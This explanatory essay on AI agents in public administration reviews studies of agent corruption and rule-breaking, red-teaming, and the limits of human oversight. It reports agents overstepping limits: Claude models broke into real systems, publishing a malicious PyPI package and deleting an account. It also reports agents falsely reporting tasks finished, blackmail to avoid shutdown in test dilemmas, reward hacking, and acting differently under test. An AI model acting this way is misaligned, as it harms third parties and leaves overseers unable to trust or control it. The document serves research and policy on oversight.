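Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) simulated a government made up of AI agents in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*. Each agent represented an institution, such as the treasury, the parliament or the central bank, with its own goals and powers. The agents read about recent events and wrote what they would do next. A separate program passed on messages and worked out the results.

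The researchers tried three authority structures, which they labelled communist, socialist and federal. They warn that these are stylised templates, not models of real countries. The communist structure concentrates power in a party leadership and a planning authority. The socialist structure has an elected parliament, a constitutional court and bodies representing workers and cooperatives. The federal structure divides power among a president, Congress, independent agencies and the courts.

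Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read the transcripts in segments and looked for abuse of office for private benefit, such as bribery, falsified records or blocked audits. A run counted as a "governance failure" if any segment passed set thresholds for seriousness and confidence.

| Model | Communist template | Socialist template | Federal template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
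| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 (smallest version) | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 (4 billion parameters) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only 8 to 12 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 10% is one run in ten, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 44.5%. Its 80% has an interval of 44.4% to 97.5%. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap this wide, but this is the largest gap between templates for any model, and luck tends to inflate the largest result in a set.

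Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of authority matters more than the choice of model, except for models that fail everywhere. That seems too strong, because the models' rates range from 10% to 100% under the socialist template alone. The researchers credit shared oversight for the low rates under that template. But the federal template also divides power, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse under it than under the centralised one. The federal template had more agents than the socialist one (28 versus 23), so it may have produced more text in which the judge could find fault.

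The judge also made mistakes. In a sample of 200 segments, human annotators agreed with 82% of its flags, and it missed 26% of the segments they considered corrupt. The researchers infer that their rates are slightly too low. That is reasonable for single segments, but it may not hold for whole runs, because an average run contained roughly 150 segments and one false alarm could fail the run.

The study is therefore weak evidence about which constitution suits AI agents, but better evidence that a model's behavior can depend heavily on the offices and other agents around it. A model that behaved well alone might not behave well in a ministry full of other agents.

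### Rules that compete with the task

Many AI agents will work under rules that make their tasks slower or more expensive. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. An employee wanted toner cartridges, and the agent had to recommend one of five suppliers. The cheapest charged $2,800. An environmental regulation favoured suppliers with a particular certificate, and the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and delivered more slowly.

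The researchers varied the wording of the rule and what the agent knew about enforcement, and ran each combination 25 times. Across all combinations, individual models chose a certified supplier between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted a model's rate.

These averages overstate how often the agents broke a rule, because in a third of the combinations the prompt made the certificate optional, so choosing a cheaper supplier was allowed. When the prompt contained a clear command and no mention of a penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time.

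Mentioning a penalty sometimes made things worse:

| Model | Clear command, no penalty mentioned | Clear command, unlikely audit and $2,400 fine | Neutral mention of the regulation, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% |

Breaking the rule was cheaper on average because the fine only equalled the extra cost of the certified supplier and an audit was unlikely. Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100% compliance when the fine was large and an audit likely. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. Five of the twelve models kept to a clear command despite the small fine, so not all AI agents have this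 weakness.

A benefits agency could create the same incentive by accident. If it mentions in its instructions that few claimants appeal, some models might weigh the duty to hear claimants against speed. Nobody has tested this, but an agency could easily do so before writing its instructions.

Deadlines had a broader effect. When the prompt neutrally mentioned the regulation and a small fine, and the employee said the purchase was urgent, compliance fell to 9% or less in every model. Adding an instruction to follow all laws regardless of the user's request restored 100% compliance in only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash. This is worrying for governments that judge managers on how quickly they adopt agents.

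Two other benchmarks had similar results. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models harmless-sounding requests that an agent could carry out lawfully or unlawfully under European Union law. The models acted lawfully in 38.1% to 55.3% of the trials in which they used the necessary software tool. The researchers discarded the other trials, which may have removed some cautious responses. Putting the text of the relevant law in the prompt made little difference to the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. All seven models are now old.

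In *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, MAC-Bench, with 4,128 scenarios in areas such as privacy and computer security. When someone senior demanded a quick result, GPT-5 completed 98.2% of its tasks but scored 35.2% for compliance, compared with 99.1% without pressure. Claims of authority reduced compliance more than urgency, emotional appeals or vague wording did. Agents that accept a chief executive's word as permission to skip a security check would be dangerous in government, where the law often limits what the most senior person may order.

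Zhao and colleagues also found that GPT-4o scored 72.1% working alone and 38.5% in a hierarchy of agents. They suggest that each agent in the hierarchy focused on its own part of the job and none checked whether the job as a whole was lawful. Governments that plan to use teams of agents would need to test the whole team.

These benchmarks show that an agent's knowing a rule and completing a task are poor evidence that it followed the rule. They don't show that agents obey rules less often than people do, because they report no results for human officials on the same tasks.

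In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) used a less artificial setting, in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead agents that had their own email accounts, lasting memory and control of a computer. Some agents followed instructions from people who had no authority over them. One disabled its own email program while trying to protect a secret, and several reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Other attacks failed; one agent, for example, refused to help forge an email. The study was a search for weaknesses, so it gives no failure rate, but it shows that an agent may need to work out who its principal is before it can stay within its authority.

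### When Claude models entered real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. All four happened during "capture-the-flag" exercises, built by an outside company, in which a model has to break into a target machine and find hidden information.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and had not specified which systems they were allowed to attack. But a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet, and they were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

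In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 planned to reach its target by publishing a malicious program on PyPI, the public site that most Python software comes from. It needed an email address to open an account, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number it could use to register one. It eventually found a free email service and published the program, which 15 outside systems installed. It then used a password leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's live database.

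Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that its environment was real. Early on, it wrote that the site's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet" and that a real upload would be an unacceptable attack. It then decided that the site was simulated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's first account, adds that the model took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that they were staged. When security scanners installed its program, it treated them as part of the exercise.

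To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that it was acting on real systems, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged the systems to be real in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to write that it might be real, but did not clearly change its actions. Only an unambiguous statement that the site was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the program there, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

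Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake when it came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise because its website was reachable. It then downloaded user records and deleted an account. In replays, Opus 4.7 acted against the company about 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system that access was forbidden cut this to about 23%, and those actions were mostly harmless reading. An explicit ban from the person in charge cut it to zero.

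A benefits agent could make the same mistake. If its login happens to give it access to a police database, it might treat that access as permission to search there for a claimant's missing address. The agency would need to explicitly prohibit such searches or, better, remove the access.

In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that its earlier assessment gave the models' written explanations too much weight. It now called the conduct misaligned because the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and pursued the task even when doing so could cause harm.

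Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions, work with other agents or pursue any goal besides the exercise. That is reassuring, because an agent that conceals its conduct is much harder to stop. But the models may not have been fully candid. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. Examining the model's internal workings gave only weak evidence that it had doubts it didn't write down.

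In some cases the models behaved better. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target and tried to abandon the task. It tried seven more times later, but the command to abandon the task didn't work. An internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, so it may have stopped by chance.

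The company was investigating its own products, although METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, has agreed to investigate separately. The assessment also leaves out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access on that occasion, so an accidental connection can't account for its unauthorised actions.

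In one of the replays, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, and 40% of the time when three of its own steps came in between. A limit that a public agency states once, at the start of a job lasting several hours, may therefore have little effect by the end.

### Does good behaviour carry over to a new office?

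Developers can train a model to behave better in situations like these, but a government will use it in situations the developers never saw. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how far such training carries over. The study started from tests in which older Claude models faced a fictional dilemma and could reach their goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

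Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of such examples.

In a much less similar set of examples, a person faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. Training on this set worked as well as training on the larger one, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader test of conduct. This is good evidence that some training affects behavior well beyond the cases it covers.

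Kutasov and colleagues also found that good test scores can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. A government that saw only the blackmail score would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

A model's earlier training can also matter. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values. So even if two products had the same final training, an agency can't assume they will behave alike in an unfamiliar case.

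Training that encourages one kind of misbehavior can also lead to others. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. In a simulated exercise, this version attacked an outside company's platform in 38% of runs, while none of the ordinary Claude models did. By analogy, an agent that learned to close benefit files by exploiting a flaw in the scoring might also become more likely to exceed other limits.

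Such problems are hard to notice before release, as the case of Mythos 5 shows. Anthropic trained one version with exercises that rewarded it for giving up when a task was legitimately blocked, and another version without them. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. A government agency choosing between two versions of an agent would also be tempted to pick the more usable one, because staff notice every day whether an agent is useful but may never see the rare case in which it oversteps.

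Training can make agents more likely to stay within their authority, and newer models have done better. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs of a simulated version of the exercise it had got wrong, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower. But Opus 5 held back less often than the older internal research model at the point where that model had begun attacking neighbouring systems.

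### What a clean test record can establish

If an agency tests an agent on realistic cases and the agent never exceeds its authority, the strength of that evidence depends on the number of cases. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the highest plausible failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately 3/*n* for small rates.

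| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | What that rate would mean in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 failures |
| 300 | About 1% | 10,000 failures |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1,000 failures |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 100 failures |

If an agent completes 300 trials without a failure, the agency can claim only that the agent fails less than 1% of the time. To claim a failure rate below one in 10,000, the agency needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure. In the simulated government, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no severe corruption in ten runs under the socialist template, but the confidence interval for its rate of severe corruption still extends to 30.8%.

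The calculation assumes that each trial adds new information. Testers often write a few cases and have a model produce variations, and an agent that handles one variation well will probably handle the others well too. Lichkovski and colleagues expanded 60 handwritten requests into 600. Accounting for the similarity between related requests widened one model's confidence interval from about 7 percentage points to about 18. An agency that tests 30,000 versions of 60 files may learn little more than it would from testing the 60 files alone.

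It also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in a test as at work. An agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass any number of tests. An agent could also behave worse in tests than at work. In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models took severely harmful actions only when they had written, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. The simulations can't show whether these models would be more careful in a real office or would wrongly conclude that it was fake, as Mythos 5 did with the internet.

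Even an honest agent can fail more often when its cases change. A benefits agent might, for example, search databases without permission in 10% of cases where the payroll register is offline. If the register is offline in one test case out of 1,000, the overall failure rate in testing would be one in 10,000, which looks excellent. During a week-long outage, the rate would be 10%.

A low overall rate of harmful behaviour can be misleading. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. Yet Mythos 5 behaved harmfully in most runs when Anthropic recreated the conditions behind its own incident. The overall rate was low because those conditions seldom occurred, and a government can't assume that they will stay rare in its offices.

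### Evidence that would raise or lower trust

An agency would have better grounds for trust if it tested the exact agent it planned to use, on its own systems, with cases the supplier had never seen. Many of those cases should have no permitted solution, because the Claude incidents began when models couldn't finish their task legitimately. Others should include a tight deadline, a superior who claims authority he doesn't have, and a database the agent can open but may not use.

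The agent could also work on live files for several months without the power to act, while officials made the real decisions. That would supply thousands of representative cases and make it harder for the agent to recognise that it was being tested. The most important result would be whether the agent stopped and asked at the right moments without being reminded of the rules again. An outside body should run part of the programme and repeat it after every significant update, since 30,000 trials of last year's model are weak evidence of how this year's will behave.

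An agent should be trusted less if it does well on published tests but badly on unfamiliar ones, or if it behaves differently when a prompt hints that someone is watching. One unauthorised search should count heavily if the agent had evidence of the limit and explained it away, because it could reason the same way wherever the rule is inconvenient. That risk would remain if the supplier fixed only the one case.

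Agencies can also reduce how much they need to prove about an agent by limiting what it can access. Anthropic thinks its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Similarly, a benefits agent with no login for the police database can't search it, however it interprets its instructions. Limiting access works less well when an agent needs broad access to do its job. A security service's agent might have lawful access to the messages of all 54,495 people flagged at the stricter threshold, but permission to read them only under certain conditions. If tests showed only that it broke those conditions less than 1% of the time, it could still read the messages of more than 500 people unlawfully.

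## Can officials supervise decisions made by AI agents?

Even a well-tested agent will get some cases wrong, so governments usually promise that an official will review its work, and several of the laws described earlier require this. Suppose an agent proposes to stop the housing benefit of the woman with the late wages, and an official has to approve it first. To protect the claimant, the official needs time to open the payslip, a record of what the agent looked at, and enough knowledge of benefit law to see that late wages might count as exceptional. The official also needs the authority to say no, and a manager who won't penalize her for doing so when the backlog grows.

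These conditions depend on one another. An official with an hour for each case but no access to the payslip can't find the mistake, and one who finds it but fears a bad appraisal may let it pass. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, the agency needs evidence that its reviewers catch errors, and a signature on every file is little evidence of that.

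### What 41 policies assume

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, looked for such evidence. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts from around the world and found that they provide for human oversight in three ways.

| What the policy asks for | Number of policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits or safeguards on decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | A token human signature is enough to escape the rule |
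| Officials who keep their discretion | 14 | People often overrule algorithms in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No policy defines it precisely, and the usual aids, such as explanations, can make people trust wrong advice more |

Green's first conclusion is that people can't reliably do the checking these policies expect. For example, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they really were. American judges do overrule risk scores, but frequently to jail people the algorithm would have released.

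Green also concludes that oversight policies make unreliable systems look safe. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to its human reviewers, who may also end up taking the blame. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS risk score in sentencing as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does change one, a judge's discretion won't reliably correct the score's errors.

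He proposes replacing this reliance on individual reviewers with "institutional oversight". An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a particular decision, and show by experiment that its staff can oversee the algorithm. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm isn't trustworthy, officials should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the algorithm can do most of the deciding, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm.

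Green wrote about algorithms that produce scores and predictions, and much of his evidence comes from experiments. He also cites an exception in Allegheny County, where staff overrode many of the child-welfare screening tool's errors. Review evidently works in some offices, which supports his demand that each agency test it.

### How people respond to a wrong machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. Psychologists were already studying it in the 1990s. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants made an identification and then received advice from an AI system. The rate at which they switched to a wrong answer on its advice was 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% at the US Military Academy at West Point. The experiment didn't measure the other form of automation bias, in which people overlook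 a problem because the machine hasn't flagged it.

Supervision also depends on how much effort it takes to correct the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. A benefits agency could easily create this problem by letting officials approve a proposal with one click but requiring a written explanation to reject it. Green mentions agencies that require both written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override.

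Experiments from before 2025 used weaker AI and are mainly of historical interest, but they show that people can also go wrong by trusting a machine too little. In 2023, the European Commission's research centre had 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some received advice from a system that favoured men and Germans, with a warning that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that participants followed this system as often as a fairer one (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

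They didn't follow either very closely, though. Even when a system strongly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the result algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Similarly, an official who knows that her agency wants to recover money may hesitate to overrule an AI agent that recovers it.

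*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a review of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, although the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. The combination usually beat both when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If this pattern holds for agents, review by officials will help most where they have knowledge the agent lacks, and may do harm where the agent is better at the task.

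Trained officials may supervise AI better than experiments suggest. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The four that did not find bias all tested experts on work that resembled their own, and studies that did find bias under those conditions found much less of it. But experts tend to have more time in an experiment than in a busy benefits office.

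### Ten thousand cases a day

If an AI agent makes 10,000 benefits decisions a day and a proper review takes six minutes, reviewing them all would take 1,000 hours a day, or 125 people each working eight hours without a break.

| Reviewers | Time for each case if they review everything | Share of cases they can review at six minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 6 minutes | 100% |
| 50 | 2 minutes 24 seconds | 40% |
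| 10 | About 29 seconds | 8% |

An official can read the agent's summary in 29 seconds, but she can hardly open the payslip and compare its dates with the rules in that time. An agency that uses an agent to save money also has a reason not to hire 125 people to check it.

More reviewers would not fully solve the problem, because a good agent makes very few errors for them to find. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, an official who reviews 80 cases a day will see an error on most days. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, she will see one about every two and a half weeks, and she has to stay alert through roughly 1,000 correct cases to catch it.

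Officials who hand work to machines also lose practice, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an "irony of automation". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the same is happening with AI agents. They want organisations to rotate reviewers, train them to notice fatigue and preserve their skill in the underlying work. This would add to the staffing problem. If each reviewer spent one day a week deciding cases without the agent, the agency would need about 156 people instead of 125.

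Time pressure may also wear down reviewers' judgement. The psychologist Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that people in his own research came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers. When those systems later gave wrong guidance, these people were worse at detecting even obvious errors. A one-afternoon trial could miss this effect.

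### Why agents are harder to review than scores

An official can compare a risk score with the file, but an agent works through many steps, so there may be no single decision to check. Suppose that on Monday the agent labels the woman's back pay as a bonus. On Tuesday it uses that label to calculate her income, and on Friday it proposes to stop her benefit. The official who sees Friday's proposal will find the sums correct. To catch the mistake, the official would have to question a label that the agent chose four days earlier, perhaps in another agency's database.

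Passi and Singh (2026) studied this problem in a biology laboratory that tests AI agents. Their report from the research institute Data & Society, *The Oversight Fallacy*, describes three ways to oversee an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it while it runs, and steering it with instructions and limits before it starts.

Auditing is difficult because agents leave long records. In one example, five cooperating agents had to find the two American cities farthest apart from west to east where presidents were born. Their log of 90 messages ran to 7,230 words, which would take a person half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. If each of the 10,000 benefit cases left a log of that length, the agency would need 625 full-time staff just to read them.

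An auditor who checks only an agent's answer, and not its log, can miss a bad method. The laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging the results for each fly. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. A benefits agent could similarly use a shortcut that gets one claimant's income right and the next claimant's wrong.

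An official who monitors an agent could stop a mistake before it does harm, but has to make sense of the agent's work while it is still changing. Many systems therefore pause and ask for approval. Mitchell and colleagues warn of "approval fatigue", where people who get too many requests stop reading them.

Steering avoids some of this work by ruling out certain actions in advance. But short instructions leave the agent a lot of discretion, as in the permit office, and Passi and Singh note that spelling out every detail defeats the purpose of delegating.

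Experiments with agents show similar problems. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had twelve employees of a large technology company supervise an agent that used a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong result.

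The researchers then designed a better display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a new test, twelve participants found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. The groups were small, so a modest benefit is still possible, but an agency shouldn't assume that a clearer display makes its reviewers more accurate.

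People do notice obvious errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling confident, partly because they ran general checks that couldn't have revealed them. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that software developers also take shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that code is correct. The mislabelled back pay would be a hidden defect, since the agent would finish the case and produce a tidy letter.

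Public bodies also organise supervision in a way that suits AI agents poorly. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from federal, state and municipal agencies for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. Separate units for matters such as data protection and cybersecurity typically approved a project when it began or changed, but generally did not supervise it afterwards. Staff outside the digital units had heavy workloads and few digital skills, and tended to see oversight as another burden.

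Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments using agents must do much of the continuous supervision themselves, with some central coordination. Their six interviews in one country can't show how common these arrangements are, but a one-time approval is clearly a weak check on an agent that meets new kinds of cases every week.

### Alternatives to reviewing every case

American officials disagreed publicly about human review in October 2026. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, who said that after staffing and budget cuts "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wanted agents to do the work and report back, but only in an agency with strong risk management, and with "minimal privileges" and continuous monitoring of the networks and tools they use. Ajay Phogat,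 an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping people involved and compared the situation to giving a child a gun, where the adult remains responsible for what happens.

Rojas is right that an agency can't review cases with staff it doesn't have, but his proposal deals mainly with security. Monitoring a network could show that an agent had opened a forbidden database, but not that it had misread a payslip it was allowed to open. Phogat's principle would hold officials responsible for such mistakes, but it wouldn't give them six minutes to review each case.

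Agencies have several other options, and each fails in a different way.

| Measure | What it is good for | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Finding repeated mistakes | Most people harmed are not in the sample |
| Checks on override rates | Spotting reviewers who approve everything | The rate doesn't show who was right |
| Delays before irreversible acts | Letting someone object in time | Nobody may be looking |
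| Narrow permissions | Making some acts impossible | The agent can still decide badly within them |
| AI reviewers | Reading every case | They may share the agent's errors |
| Public approval before adoption | Rejecting a bad system early | The system may change afterwards |

Random audits make better use of a small staff than a 29-second glance at every decision, if the aim is to discover patterns. At six minutes per case, ten reviewers could audit 800 of the 10,000 daily decisions. Suppose the agent mishandles late wages, which appear in one case in 1,000. The auditors would see about four such cases a week, so they could notice the problem fairly soon and have it fixed for everyone. But about 46 other people would have lost money that week without anyone checking their files.

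Override rates are hard to interpret. Some official guidance treats a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the machine as a rubber stamp. But suppose the agent is wrong in 1% of cases and an official overrules it in 1%. She may have caught every error or overruled only correct decisions, and the override rate would be the same. Setting a target rate would encourage officials to overrule good decisions to meet it. Comparing overrides across racial groups, as Green suggests, is a more useful check.

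A delay works best when the agency tells the affected person about it. If the agency writes to the woman two weeks before it stops her benefit, she can explain the late wages, which she knows more about than any reviewer. The agency will overpay some people while it waits, and the delay won't help those who are too ill or frightened to reply. An agency can't warn people under secret surveillance, so a delay helps them only if a judge or inspector examines the case before the delay ends.

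Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do even when no official is watching, as with the benefits agent that had no login for the police database. But every useful permission also allows some mistakes. For example, an agent that can only draft letters can still draft a persuasive letter for the wrong person.

A second AI system could read all 10,000 cases and their logs. The evidence on using AI to help people check AI is discouraging, though old. Recchia and colleagues gave participants answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and let them research the questions online. Some also got guidance from the same model on how to check its answers. The guidance did not help overall, and both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

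A separate system that only chooses which cases people examine may be more promising. If it flagged 500 cases a day, ten reviewers could examine all of them and still have time for 300 chosen at random from the rest. The random cases would show what the system was missing, which matters most if it comes from the same supplier as the agent making the decisions and makes the same mistakes.

Green's model for public approval is an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. City departments must get the council's permission before they use surveillance technology. They must publish a report on the technology's uses and effects, which the council discusses at an open meeting. A council could use the same procedure to decide how many wrongly stopped benefits it will tolerate, or to refuse the system. Nobody could make that choice by reviewing individual cases. But the approval would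 cover the version of the agent the council voted on, so it should lapse when a supplier's update significantly changes how the agent decides. A national security service would also find it hard to publish such a report in full.

### A trial that would show whether review works

An agency can plant errors to test whether its reviewers catch them. It would take closed cases whose correct outcome experienced officials agree on, add mistakes of the kind an agent makes, and mix the altered cases into the reviewers' ordinary work. A small team would know which cases were planted and ensure that none affected a real claimant. As in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some mistakes should be obvious and others hidden, such as a wrong label early in the log.

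Only about one case in 100 should contain a planted error, because reviewers who see errors constantly will be more alert than in normal work. The agency would randomly give some reviewers six minutes for each case and others 29 seconds. It could also have some reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's proposal, which Green says can improve decisions. The trial should last months to capture the growing reliance that Spatola describes.

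The agency would need about 400 planted errors per group to estimate each group's catch rate to within roughly five percentage points. Ten reviewers with six minutes for each case would reach that number in ten weeks. The agency would need somewhat more planted errors if a few reviewers were much better than the rest.

The trial must also count the correct decisions that reviewers change for the worse. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong.

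| What the reviewers do | Wrong decisions that remain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 |
| Correct half of the errors | 50 |
| Correct half of the errors, but wrongly reverse 1% of the correct decisions | 149 |

In the last row, reviewers correct 50 errors but introduce more than 50 new ones. That might be acceptable if the new mistakes were mostly small overpayments and the corrected ones would have led to evictions, so the agency should record who bears each kind of error. Green would require tests of human review before an agency adopts a system, and assume review doesn't work until the agency shows that it does.

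## Who answers when an automated state decision does harm?

Even good reviewers will miss some of an agent's mistakes, and somebody has to answer for any harm that results. That can mean being responsible for causing it, owing the victim an explanation, paying for the damage, or facing punishment or removal from office. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) uses a similar list: responsibility, "answerability" and sanctions. Payment is a separate item here because a government can compensate someone even when no official did anything wrong.

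An AI agent that causes harm can write an explanation, but the explanation isn't always faithful, and the agent faces no penalty for a misleading one. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency* that AI systems act with a high degree of independence but lack legal personhood. An agent therefore owns nothing and can't pay damages. A government agency can switch it off, which protects later claimants, but few victims would regard that as punishment. People and organisations therefore have to explain the decision reliably, pay the damages and accept any punishment. Three well-documented scandals show how slowly that can happen, though none of them involved an AI agent.

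### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. The welfare agency took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the average with the income they had reported each fortnight. Suppose a man earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits. His average income was 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so he appeared to have hidden income for six months. If he couldn't explain the difference, the agency demanded money back.

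The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million of it, according to the Federal Court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging people's income might not fit the legislation, and a tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on it. The proposal to cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

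One official told colleagues that averaging would be a last resort after manual checks. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that the agency expected 867,000 interventions over three years and that he knew it could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand. Manual checks could have covered only about a tenth of them.

A Royal Commission found in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). It also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. A separate inquiry found that 12 public servants had broken their code of conduct a total of 97 times (Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry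 Taskforce*).

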